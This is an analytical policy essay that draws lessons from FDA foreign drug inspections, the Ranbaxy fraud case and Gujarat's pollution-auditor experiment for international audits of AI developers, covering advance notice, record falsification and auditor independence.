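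The two assessments differ mainly in how much secrecy they try to preserve. Harack and colleagues want a system that would work even in difficult conditions, where developers can train a large model across many small data centers, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. Whole-Lab Inspection could start much sooner, because the two countries would give up most of the secrecy that the Oxford proposals are meant to protect.

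Governments would probably take years to negotiate either kind of treaty. A rule on market access could take effect sooner, but a developer could escape it by giving up the market. Under a treaty, the developer's own government would have to enforce the inspectors' right to enter, so leaving a foreign market would not exempt the developer from inspection.

### Military and trade secrets

Drug manufacturers admit FDA investigators even though they too have trade secrets, but an FDA investigator has no drug company to pass those secrets to. American officials inspecting a Chinese AI laboratory, or Chinese officials inspecting one in San Francisco, would work for a government that wants its own country's AI companies to stay ahead. AI developers may also do military work.

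AI Frontiers replies that letting inspectors in would change little because the secrets are already leaking. Employees move between companies and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks. This argument is persuasive for ideas that hundreds of employees already know, but less so for everything else. An inspector under the proposal would lawfully read the whole record every day and could ask the engineers to explain it, while a spy gets fragments, may misunderstand them and risks arrest.

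Military secrets are harder to accommodate. If a company keeps inspectors away from its defense work, they cannot tell whether a forbidden training run is going on there too, but letting them in exposes that work. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

The objection is weaker against an ordinary audit of safety practices. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer ran the tests it reported needs the test logs, the version of the model that was tested and perhaps an hour with the staff who ran the tests, but not the training code or the company's plans for its next model. Inspectors have to look almost everywhere only when they must show that no secret training run exists. Governments that want to check safety practices can therefore ask for much less than Whole-Lab Inspection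 would require.

The exclusions in the drug statute suggest what an AI law could let developers withhold, but copying them unchanged would fail, because auditors who could see no research data would miss most of the evidence about safety. The exception for new drugs is a better starting point, because it lets inspectors see research that a company depends on to sell a product. An AI law could similarly let auditors examine any research that a developer cites to show that its model is safe, and keep the rest confidential. It would need a separate rule for powerful models that a company uses only internally, since the company may never make a public safety claim about them.

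### The American bills

Three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026 would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how well they could reach a foreign developer, such as one in Hangzhou.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule like this can apply to foreign developers as easily as to American ones if it covers any model offered to American users. The regulator could then refuse approval to a developer that kept auditors out.

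The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This is closer to an FDA inspection, but the government could compel it only in the United States. Evaluators could enter a Chinese company's California office, but that office might contain nothing relevant. They would need the company's consent and Chinese visas to work at its headquarters.

Some developers might object less to the FRONTIER Act's private auditors than to American officials. But Chinese espionage law would still apply to these auditors, and the Chinese government could see little difference between an American official and an auditor who must report to one.

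Congress cannot authorize anyone to enter a building in China, whatever these bills say about foreign companies, but it can penalize refusal, as it did for drugs in 2012. A short clause could do the same for AI by making it unlawful to offer a model in the United States if its developer delays, denies or limits an audit. Without such a clause, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous before blocking it, and it might lack the evidence because the developer had kept auditors out.

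### An open-weight developer with nothing to sell

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a powerful model's weights for free. It has no American customers, office or bank account. Thousands of American businesses download the model and run it on their own computers. The US government then asks to see how the company tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, and the company does not reply.

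The government cannot threaten to end the company's American sales, because the company has none. The drug maker in Yangzhou was in a similar position in 2023, when it told the FDA that it no longer shipped to the United States. The FDA had little need to inspect it then, since its drugs were not reaching American patients. But an open-weight model can reach American users without its developer exporting anything.

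The government does have power over the American companies that run the model for others. It could forbid large cloud providers to host models whose developers refuse audits. This would put pressure on a developer that wants a wide audience or hopes to sell a paid version later. A developer that wants neither could ignore the ban, which also wouldn't affect copies on people's own machines.

Only the Chinese government could force such a company to admit inspectors. The US government could seek a treaty, or persuade China to audit the company itself and share the results. Until then, Americans could examine the published weights, but could not make the company disclose which tests it had skipped or what had gone wrong during training.

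### Foreign inspectors at OpenAI and Anthropic

The positions are reversed when India or the European Union wants to inspect an American developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have many customers in both places and would lose revenue if they had to leave. A large market such as the European Union can restrict access, which gives the companies a reason to consider an inspection. A small country has less bargaining power, because a developer might find it cheaper to leave than to admit another team of auditors.

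The companies have shown some interest in international oversight. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message. Their endorsement doesn't commit them to admitting inspectors from the Indian government, but it suggests that the companies might not be the main obstacle.

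The US government might be an obstacle to foreign inspections of American AI developers. It controls visas, and its export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. American officials could argue that an inspector from Brussels would learn military secrets or favor European competitors. Chinese officials could give much the same reasons for excluding Americans from DeepSeek. If the US government used these arguments against its allies, it would find it harder to object when the Chinese government did the same.

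Countries that trust each other may be able to rely on each other's AI audits, as some already do with drug inspections. An American agency could audit OpenAI and share the findings with the EU and India, which would then have less need to send their own staff. The audits would have to be thorough enough for other governments to rely on. Those governments would also want some way to check them, perhaps by sending an observer to a few audits each year.

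OpenAI and Anthropic have not offered their models in mainland China, so China cannot gain entry by threatening to block their sales. It is also unlikely to accept an American agency's findings about American companies. To get its own inspectors into the companies' laboratories, China would have to offer American inspectors entry to Chinese ones.

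## Advance notice of inspections

An inspector with a right to enter still has to decide how much notice to give the company. Since 2008, GAO has questioned whether the FDA's foreign inspections, which are usually announced, are equivalent to its surprise inspections at home, because a factory with time to prepare may look better than it normally does. The FDA tried surprise inspections abroad in a pilot in India from 2014 to 2015 and in a trial that began in 2022. Since 2025, its policy has been to do more surprise inspections abroad.

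### How much warning factories get

How much notice a foreign factory gets has depended mostly on where the investigators live. FDA officials told GAO in 2019 that investigators flying in from the United States generally gave about 12 weeks' notice. Staff at the FDA's China office gave five business days for a surveillance inspection and none for a for-cause inspection. Staff at the India office gave three to five days, but could give as little as 30 minutes. In fiscal 2018, these resident investigators took part in only 27 percent of the inspections in China and 10 percent of those in India, so most plants in both countries had about 12 weeks to prepare. The notice periods are the officials' estimates, because the FDA's database had no field for notice until June 2020. *The management of good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections*, a review of published research, reports that regulators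 typically give four to six weeks' notice.

In the FDA's current trial, a plant gets at least eight weeks' notice of a preannounced inspection. It gets 72 hours' notice or less of an unannounced one, and sometimes less than an hour, according to GAO. A plant may therefore have three days to clean a storeroom and brief its staff before an "unannounced" inspection.

No law requires the FDA to warn foreign plants before an inspection. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025), a set of slides for an industry conference, says the FDA announces some inspections mainly to make sure that the right records and people will be there. For foreign inspections, the slides also list visas, travel, site access, investigators' safety, translators and the high cost of the trip as reasons. *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (FDAnews, 2022) mentions unreliable transportation in remote areas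 and economic zones where investigators need an escort.

Most of these reasons concern travel, and they matter less when the investigators already live in the country. Having records and staff available matters most in a preapproval inspection, where the company has to assemble the data behind its application. Of the 18 investigators GAO interviewed in 2019, three saw some benefit in giving notice, but 14 saw drawbacks, chiefly that a plant could fix problems before the inspection. Twelve generally preferred to come unannounced.

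With long notice, a careless company could follow the rules only around inspections. Altaf Lal, who ran the FDA's India office when the first pilot began, objected to this practice: "You can't have the month of January as your good manufacturing month." Suppose the FDA inspects a plant for a week every three years and gives 12 weeks' notice, and the plant can fix every problem in that time. The plant could then ignore the rules for 143 of the 156 weeks, or 92 percent of the time, and still pass.

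### The India pilot of 2014 and 2015

Lal took over the India office in 2013, soon after Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, pleaded guilty to seven felonies over falsified quality data. *Bottle of Lies* (2019), by the journalist Katherine Eban, describes the pilot, drawing on roughly 20,000 internal FDA documents. Lal persuaded headquarters to end long notice for all inspections in India. From January 2014, plants there got at most one business day's notice. A colleague, Atul Agrawal, booked investigators' travel through the US embassy because staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking plans to the industry.

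Agrawal scheduled the first visit, to a Ranbaxy plant in northern India, for a Monday, but moved it to Sunday because he feared that word had leaked. Two investigators went straight to the quality control laboratory and found dozens of workers backdating forms to prepare for the next day. The workers had a notebook listing the documents they needed to forge. Flies swarmed in a room where staff prepared samples, because the windows were stuck open and trash lay outside. The FDA sent a warning letter and blocked the plant's drugs.

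This one visit is better evidence about advance notice than most statistics, because the same team visiting the same plant on Monday morning would probably have found much of the paperwork complete. It also suggests that a leak a few days before an inspection can be nearly as useful to a company as an official letter.

On later visits, investigators found birds inside a plant that was supposed to be sterile. At another site, the records of sterility tests were in perfect order, but the samples did not exist. Surprise probably mattered more in the first case, because a company with advance notice could have removed the birds. In the second, an inspector could have asked to see the samples even on an announced visit.

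According to Eban, the share of inspections that received the worst grade rose by almost 60 percent under the pilot. A rise of that size would take a rate of 10 percent to 16 percent. Surprise may not explain the whole rise. After the Ranbaxy case, investigators had good reason to look harder at Indian plants, and the FDA may have sent them first to the plants it most suspected. The pilot also stopped companies from arranging investigators' travel, which could have changed the results by itself. Nobody can separate these effects without a similar group of plants that still received long notice.

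The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015 according to Eban, or in August according to GAO. It later told a journalist only that it had ended the pilot after evaluating it. It gave GAO more detail, saying that the pilot lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for judging it, and that the agency needed to analyze the data, including the effects on its own resources and on companies in India. Eban points to the political pressure on the FDA at the time to approve more cheap generic drugs. That pressure was real, but it doesn't prove that officials ended the pilot because of it.

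About a year later, FDA officials told Indian regulators and drug executives that the agency would again give advance notice of routine inspections. The agency kept some of the pilot's methods, such as briefing investigators before each visit. It had made short-notice visits for about 19 months without determining whether they worked better. In 2019, an FDA investigator who favored short-notice visits told GAO that the agency had no data to test whether they were better.

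### The trial that began in 2022

In late 2020 Congress told the FDA to spend $3.5 million on new pilots of unannounced and short-notice inspections in India and China. This time the agency planned how to compare announced and unannounced inspections before starting. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* describes a controlled study based on a statistical model. The FDA intends to make about 250 visits of each kind across the two countries. It will compare the costs and the number and type of violations, and examine the barriers to treating foreign and domestic plants alike.

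Visits in India began in March 2022. Those in China were still on hold in April 2022 because of COVID-19 restrictions, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*. By May 2024 the FDA had begun 94 unannounced and 20 preannounced inspections in India, and 16 unannounced and 12 preannounced inspections in China. The total was 142 of about 500 inspections, or 28 percent.

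An internal evaluation in April 2023 of the first phase in India examined whether surprise visits would waste expensive trips. Investigators could not complete two inspections as planned. One plant had gone out of business. The other was already under an import alert, and its staff said it was not ready for inspection. In both cases the FDA sent the investigators to another plant the next day, so it lost only a day each time. On two other visits, investigators found another country's regulator already at work in the plant, which caused no difficulty. FDA officials told GAO that they saw no need to redesign the trial.

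The FDA does not yet have a final answer on whether inspectors find more violations when they arrive unannounced, and plans its final evaluation after the last visits in both countries. Sweeney said the trial was about 61 percent complete in October 2025, and named staffing, logistics and cost as the obstacles. *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026), a report from another conference, put the figure at about 62 percent in early March 2026. If the plan was still for about 500 visits, the FDA had completed only about five more in four months.

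The design is much better than that of the first pilot, but the results will need careful interpretation. By May 2024 the FDA had made nearly five times as many unannounced as preannounced visits in India. If most of the preannounced visits come years later, changes in the plants or in FDA practice could be mistaken for the effect of notice. And if only one investigator goes on each preannounced visit, instead of the two on each unannounced visit, any extra findings on unannounced visits may be partly due to the larger team.

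The trial may also be too small to detect the effect of surprise from grades alone. Suppose that 11 percent of preannounced visits lead to the worst grade, in line with past foreign inspections, and that surprise raises the rate by 60 percent, to about 18 percent. With 250 visits in each group, the trial would have only about a 56 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level. If the starting rate were 15 percent, the chance would be a little over 70 percent. The number of violations per visit should be a more sensitive measure, since investigators find problems at most plants.

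### The 2025 policy and the figures for 2026

In May 2025, before the trial had finished, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants that make food, medicines and other medical products for Americans. Commissioner Martin Makary called the existing practice a "double standard" that favored foreign companies. This fairness argument doesn't depend on the trial's result, because an American manufacturer that gets no warning could reasonably object to its foreign competitors getting one, even if surprise visits found no more problems than announced ones.

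The announcement also said that the FDA found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign plants had advance notice. That figure appears to cover everything the agency regulates. For drug plants alone, about the same share of foreign and domestic inspections ended in the worst grade in fiscal years 2018 through 2020. Neither comparison isolates the effect of notice, because foreign and American plants differ in many other ways.

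*Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* (August 2026), by two senior FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, reports how often the agency's offices in India and China now make unannounced visits. The table adds approximate numbers of visits, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Total inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India office, fiscal 2025 | 139 | 47% | about 65 | about 74 |
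| India office, part of fiscal 2026 | 76 | 87% | about 66 | about 10 |
| China office, fiscal 2025 | 192 | 19% | about 36 | about 156 |
| China office, part of fiscal 2026 | 114 | 61% | about 70 | about 44 |

The China office had already made almost twice as many unannounced visits as in the whole of the previous year. The India office had made about the same number as the year before, but the unannounced share of its visits rose because it made far fewer announced ones. The figures came out about two months before the fiscal year ended, so the final numbers will be higher. According to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*, a senior FDA official has since said that the agency made more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025.

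These figures are good evidence that unannounced inspections are practical, because the China office made most of its visits without long notice despite visas, safety and the risk of finding an empty building. They don't measure whether drugs have become safer. To show that, the FDA would need evidence that plants under the new policy have fewer violations over time, or that fewer defective drugs reach patients.

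The policy may also interfere with the trial. A fair comparison needs plants that still receive eight weeks' notice, but the India office made only about ten announced visits of any kind in most of a year. If the FDA stops giving long notice before it finishes inspecting the preannounced group, it may never learn how much the change achieved.

### What notice hides and what it leaves visible

Some evidence suggests that notice makes little difference. EFPIA, a trade association of research-based drug companies in Europe, surveys its members each year about the inspections they receive. EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) reports that announced and unannounced inspections had similar outcomes and that the lack of notice mainly affected logistics. The edition covering 2023, when 10 percent of inspections were unannounced, reports the same finding.

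The survey covers an unusual set of factories, though. More than three-quarters of the sites that received foreign inspectors were in the European Economic Area, the United States or Singapore, and the companies reported the outcomes themselves. A plant that follows the rules every day has little to tidy up, so advance notice should make little difference there. A regulator can't infer from the survey what to expect from the worst plants in India or China.

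*Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* found that 16.2 percent of unannounced inspections in Finland ended in a C, the second-lowest grade, compared with 6.5 percent of announced ones. The gap was widest for things that staff could fix at the last minute. Poor grades for displaying the previous inspection report were 11.7 times as common in unannounced inspections, while those for storeroom hygiene were 9.2 times as common and those for work clothes 7.8 times. In dairies, however, the top grade was slightly more common in unannounced inspections. Officials may have chosen to surprise businesses they already distrusted, which would exaggerate the overall gap. But that would not easily explain why the gap was so much wider for work clothes and displaying the report than for other items.

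Some FDA investigators similarly told GAO that they can still find serious problems on an announced visit by examining electronic records, which may show when someone created, changed or deleted them. Announced visits can also lead to enforcement. When the FDA sent warning letters to four companies in India and Germany in early 2026, only two of the inspections that led to the letters had been unannounced, according to *FDA warns four firms in India and Germany for GMP, BIMO violations* (Eglovitch, 2026).

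### What eight weeks would change at an AI developer

AI audits are too new to have a record like this, so the lesson for AI has to come from how quickly a developer could alter each kind of evidence.

A developer might learn on March 2 that foreign auditors will arrive on April 27. Over those eight weeks, it could cut the number of employees who can copy its most powerful model's weights from 300 to 40, turn on stricter monitoring of the AI agents its engineers use, and run two safety tests it skipped before the last release. Managers could rewrite the release checklist and rehearse likely questions with everyone the auditors might interview. The auditors would find a careful company, and nobody would have forged or backdated anything. In May, after the auditors had left, the developer could give the other 260 employees their access back.

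A drug company that replaces a faulty ventilation system before an inspection still has the new system afterward. But many safeguards at an AI developer are settings that an administrator can tighten or loosen in minutes. Advance notice could therefore produce less lasting improvement at an AI developer than at a drug factory, even if both perform equally well during the inspection.

The table sorts the evidence an auditor might want by what a developer could do to it in eight weeks.

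| Evidence | What the developer could do | Where traces of the earlier state might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Update them, or write missing ones | Older versions in the company's document system |
| Staff interviews | Rehearse answers; send a critic on leave | Former employees; old messages |
| Access to weights | Shorten the list of people who can copy them | Access logs, if the company still has them |
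| Filters and monitoring | Choose stricter settings | Answers that customers saved in earlier months |
| Skipped tests | Run them late | Test dates that fall after the release |
| Undeclared training | Stop it and move the files | An outside cloud provider's bills and usage records |
| Released models | Change the version customers use | Copies of open weights on other people's machines |

Third parties hold the strongest evidence, because the developer cannot rewrite it. From the records of a cloud provider that rents chips to a developer, an auditor could learn that someone used thousands of chips for six weeks in the autumn, though not necessarily what for. This works less well for companies such as Google and Alibaba, which run their own cloud services. Developers also cannot easily withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. If a developer claims that an earlier open-weight model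 refused requests for help with cyberattacks, an auditor can download a copy and test it. If customers can reach a model only over the internet, the developer may have retired the old version, so the law would have to require it to keep a copy.

Electronic logs fall in between. A time stamp is useful only if the people under investigation cannot change it, and an administrator at an AI company may be able to. Logs can also disappear without any dishonesty. If a company automatically deletes detailed access records after 30 days and gets eight weeks' notice of an audit, all the records from before the announcement will be gone when the auditors arrive.

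A regulator could prevent this by announcing the visit and ordering the developer to preserve its records in the same message. It could also ask for a hash of each log file that day. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The regulator would receive only the codes, so it would learn nothing about the files' contents. When the auditors arrived eight weeks later, they could recalculate the codes to see whether anyone had altered a file. If developers had to send hashes every month, they could not rewrite old logs without being detected, even if news of an inspection leaked. Hashes would not expose a log that was false from the start, or a file for which the developer sent no hash.

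The right amount of notice therefore depends on what auditors want to find out. They should arrive unannounced and look at once if they want to know who can copy the weights today or what an internal AI agent has permission to do. Giving notice does less harm when they want to know whether a developer ran a particular test last winter, provided the records are safe from tampering. Notice also helps when specific engineers need to be present.

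One audit can include both unannounced and announced work. A thorough review of an AI developer takes weeks or months, so only its beginning can be a surprise. Auditors could use the first hours to copy the list of people with access, the current settings and the list of jobs running on the company's computers, and leave interviews and repeat tests until later. The investigators at Ranbaxy did something similar when they walked straight to the laboratory.

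Surprise inspections are harder to arrange abroad. An American auditor who applies for a Chinese visa alerts the Chinese government to the trip, and officials might warn the company. Auditors who live in China would avoid that problem, as the FDA's resident investigators do. A regulator could also make surprise requests remotely, such as by asking at 9 a.m. for the current access list by noon. The developer would have little time to alter the list, but the regulator would still rely on the developer to produce it.

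### Inspectors who stay on site

Under the Whole-Lab Inspection proposal, inspectors would work inside the company all year, so there would be no visits to announce in advance. The developer could not tighten its settings for eight weeks and then relax them, because the inspectors would still be there.

Whether resident inspectors could make surprise checks would depend largely on what they could do without asking the company. If they had to book interviews a week ahead and request access to each computer system, the company would get a week's notice of every check and learn what they wanted to see. They could avoid giving this warning if they were able to open the logs themselves at any hour. The FDA's experience suggests that basing inspectors in the country is not enough to end advance notice. Its China office has investigators who live there, yet the office still announced about four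 out of five inspections in fiscal 2025.

A country could probably afford permanent inspectors only at a few of the largest developers. Even there, they would see little of what the company does at other sites. If a developer moved a risky project to a rented office across town, an inspector at headquarters might hear of it only from an employee. Inspectors would then have to visit that office unannounced.

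## False records and reliance on the inspected company

Even an inspector who arrives without warning spends most of the visit reading records. A factory may have made hundreds of batches since the last inspection, and the inspector can watch only those in production during the visit. For the rest, the inspector must rely on what staff wrote down and what the laboratory's instruments stored. If those records are false, a skilled inspector can follow every procedure and still approve a plant that sells bad drugs.

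Eban's *Dirty medicine* (2013), an investigation for the magazine *Fortune*, describes a careful laboratory in New Jersey where staff write results in black ink and verify them in red. The laboratory bans correction fluid and never throws data away. These habits help only if the company wants accurate records. The FDA also depends on the company's honesty when it approves generic drugs, because it works from data that the applicant supplies. Gary Buehler, who headed the agency's generic drug office for ten years, said that "the whole house of cards will fall down" without honest applicants.

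### Poor practice, missing records and invented records

Data integrity means that records are complete, original and true. Suppose a company must test a batch of tablets after six months in storage. If a technician runs the test badly but writes down exactly what happened, that is poor practice, and an inspector can spot the mistake from the notes. If the notes are missing, the inspector can see that something is wrong, but not whether the tablets passed. If nobody ran the test and a manager typed in a passing result, the inspector may see nothing wrong.

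A company that invents its records can get a better grade than one that honestly records the same faults. Missing records are harder to interpret than invented ones, because staff may have lost them through carelessness or destroyed them to hide a failure. If a regulator punished forgery severely but treated missing records as a minor lapse, a dishonest company would do best to destroy the records of its failures.

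### The Ranbaxy case

Dinesh Thakur was a manager at Ranbaxy's offices near New Delhi. In August 2004 his boss, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to compare everything the company had told regulators with its own data. World Health Organization inspectors had found identical results from different patients in tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS medicine, a sign that a contractor had invented the tests.

Thakur's team had preliminary findings within ten days. Ranbaxy had won approval for 163 products in Brazil since 2000 and had fully and accurately tested only eight of them. Company scientists said managers had told them to test brand-name drugs in place of Ranbaxy's own. The team heard that officials had forged a written procedure, backdated it and left it overnight in a steam room to make it look old. Kumar told a committee of the board that more than 200 products in over 40 countries had partly fabricated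 data. He resigned within two days because the directors did not support his plan to withdraw the drugs and tell regulators.

That December, FDA investigators visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India and found nothing wrong.

Thakur left the company in April 2005, after it accused him of looking at pornography on his office computer. He says its computer staff planted the evidence. In August he wrote to several regulators under a false name and got no reply. He then wrote to the head of the FDA and agreed to a conference call. Ten days after the call, the agency announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS medicine for children. An official explained that only proof of fraud could reverse the decision.

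The FDA found Thakur credible, and in October its drug center asked for urgent inspections. The center advised investigators to collect documents on the day they requested them, because Thakur had said staff forged papers overnight. The FDA then gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice of the inspections. In January 2006 Thakur warned the agency that senior managers were staying at the plants and producing whatever the investigators might ask to see.

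The investigators spent five days at Paonta Sahib in February and found that staff routinely discarded raw data, which a written company procedure allowed. The chambers for testing how drugs age were full of samples, but there were no logbooks showing what the samples were or when they had gone in. The FDA also ran its own tests on Sotret, Ranbaxy's acne drug, and found that it broke down long before its expiration date.

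Ranbaxy had months to prepare for this visit, but investigators still found serious violations because Thakur had told them where to look. The FDA's 2004 visit produced a clean result, even though the fraud that Kumar described to the board was already under way. The two visits are not perfectly comparable, because the company decided around the start of 2005 to move production of its American drugs to Paonta Sahib from a more troubled plant.

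The case took seven more years. In June 2006 the FDA said it would not consider new drugs from Paonta Sahib, but it took no action against those already on sale. Federal agents searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters in New Jersey in February 2007. In September 2008 the FDA restricted imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs, including 11 it had approved after Thakur first contacted the agency.

Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies on May 13, 2013. The penalty was $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). The company admitted giving the FDA false dates for its tests, as CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* reported. Florence, Luce and colleagues (2013), in *Ranbaxy Resolves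 Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, describe tests due after three, six and nine months in storage that the company ran on the same day. Tests run this way cannot show how a drug changes over time. Ranbaxy had also refrigerated samples before testing them, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, and cold slows the breakdown that the tests are supposed to measure.

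The government did not allege that the drugs had harmed anyone, and prosecutors charged no executives. In November 2011, with the criminal case still open, the FDA let Ranbaxy sell a generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, made at an American plant that was not under investigation. Sales in the first six months came to $600 million, more than the whole penalty. The Sunday visit on which inspectors caught workers backdating forms at another Ranbaxy plant came less than a year after the plea.

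Ranbaxy's American business made the prosecution much easier, because agents with a warrant could seize computers in New Jersey.

### Peter Baker's inspections

Peter Baker was an investigator in three of the FDA's foreign offices for seven years, starting in 2012. He told a Senate committee in September 2025 that many plants had looked too good to be true, with no rejected batches or other problems. FDA investigators began to search computers with forensic methods and dig through piles of garbage.

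Investigators who search laboratory computers and trash can find records that contradict the official ones. An instrument's computer may hold three failed tests of a batch whose official file contains only a single pass. A torn page in a trash bag may show a different number from the clean copy in the archive. To deceive these investigators, a company has to falsify every copy consistently, including the ones its staff have forgotten.

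Baker and his colleagues found laboratories that certified hundreds of results a day for products nobody had tested. Elsewhere, staff ran real tests but replaced failing results with invented passes. Some companies made drugs in dirty, unregistered factories and shipped them through a clean, registered one, which investigators called the "show" facility. An inspector could examine the entire registered plant without seeing where the drugs were made.

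Eban later reported that Baker found manipulated data at about four-fifths of the plants he inspected in China. Those plants were not a random sample, because the FDA picks plants for inspection partly by risk and had asked Baker's group to look into results that seemed suspiciously good. The share among all Chinese plants that supply the United States could be much lower. Baker now runs a quality assurance company, which could benefit from stricter checks.

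Even so, the figure is far above the roughly 11 percent of foreign inspections that ended in the FDA's worst grade in fiscal 2018 through 2020. Some of the gap comes from the choice of plants, and some exists because not all manipulation is serious enough for the worst grade. Another likely reason is that many inspectors lacked the time or skill to search computers as Baker did.

Regulators may also differ in how hard they look for false records. Thakur (2026), in *Testimony of Dinesh S Thakur*, counted 60 public European inspection reports on Indian plants from 2009 to 2024. Only 16 concerned plants registered with the FDA, and none of these reports cited data integrity problems, which American investigators cite often. The Europeans may have visited plants that kept more honest records. But a country that relies on another's inspections of drug factories or AI developers should find out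 whether the inspectors search for false records or only read the records they receive.

### Interpreters from the sales department

Investigators also learn by talking to workers, and abroad they often need an interpreter. Baker said the factory usually supplied one, typically an employee from its sales department. In his experience, the answers were often incomplete and slanted toward what the investigator wanted to hear. An investigator who did not speak the language might never know that a technician had admitted skipping a test.

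The FDA planned a trial of independent interpreters but delayed it. At the 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Prescription for Trouble* (2026), Senator Andy Kim noted that there was still no requirement to use them. An independent interpreter is a small expense compared with flights, hotels and weeks of an investigator's time, and without one the FDA may miss much of what it sent the investigator to learn.

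### The Gujarat experiment

Private auditors often depend on the company they check, as a factory's interpreter does. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of reducing that dependence. Since 1996 Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

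Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 plants at random into two groups of almost equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed the rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
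- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. When the engineering colleges measured the same pollutant, they found 59 percent of plants over the limit and only 19 percent in the narrow band. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

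The new rules cut these false passes by about 80 percent. Pollution also fell, mainly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest or more competent auditors.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants received all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not assigned them separately. It would be wrong to credit the whole improvement to changing who pays the auditor. Assigning auditors at random might achieve little if the plant could still bribe the auditor and nobody repeated the readings.

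Gujarat adopted a version of the system statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors at random and the plants pay a fixed fee. Companies can therefore pay for their audits without choosing the auditors.

### What an AI developer alone can show

An AI auditor has one advantage over a drug inspector, because testing a model does not use it up, as testing a tablet does. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 497 of 500 requests for help with a biological weapon. The auditor can put the same requests to the same model. If the developer gave the regulator a hash of the weights at release, the auditor can confirm that the model is the released version. A model's answers can vary between runs, so 494 refusals would be unremarkable, but 400 would need an explanation.

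Repeating a test would not show an auditor whether the developer had run the original six times and reported the best result, or had dropped a harder test after the model failed it. The auditor would need the developer's complete logs to find out. The developer may also hold the only records of what AI agents did inside the company, what concerns staff raised and why managers approved a release.

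Outsiders can check some of a developer's records. A testing organization can keep its own copy of the results it gave the developer, a security firm can keep its report on how easily it broke in, and a customer can describe a failure that is missing from the incident log. But when a model that only employees use does something dangerous, there may be no outside witness. Auditors should spend more of their time on records of internal use, because outsiders are least likely to discover false entries there.

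They can also look for results that are too tidy. Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's American office, grew suspicious when data on two of the company's drugs matched the brand-name versions almost perfectly. She asked for the underlying data but never received it. In Gujarat, the sign was the cluster of readings just below the limit. An AI auditor might notice that a developer's models always score just short of the level at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer may have an innocent explanation, so the auditor should repeat the tests before accusing anyone.

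AI auditors may need a developer's staff to explain its records, even when everyone speaks English. The logs may be full of internal code names, and an engineer who tells the auditors which of 40 systems matter can leave one out. The audit team therefore needs people who can search the records themselves. At a Chinese developer, some of them must also read Chinese. Translation software can help with documents, but the auditors should avoid using the audited company's own model.

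### Who pays today's AI auditors

Outside organizations that assess frontier AI generally get their funding from philanthropy and AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms in confidential contracts. An organization that publishes an embarrassing finding may lose access to the next model, so even one that accepts no money from developers has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

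Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for research into other ways of paying auditors, such as an industry levy or a regulator-run fund, but do not recommend one. Gujarat's old system had similar rules. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its license for a false report, but auditors still misreported. AI regulators should therefore also consider choosing the auditor themselves and having a second team repeat part of the work.

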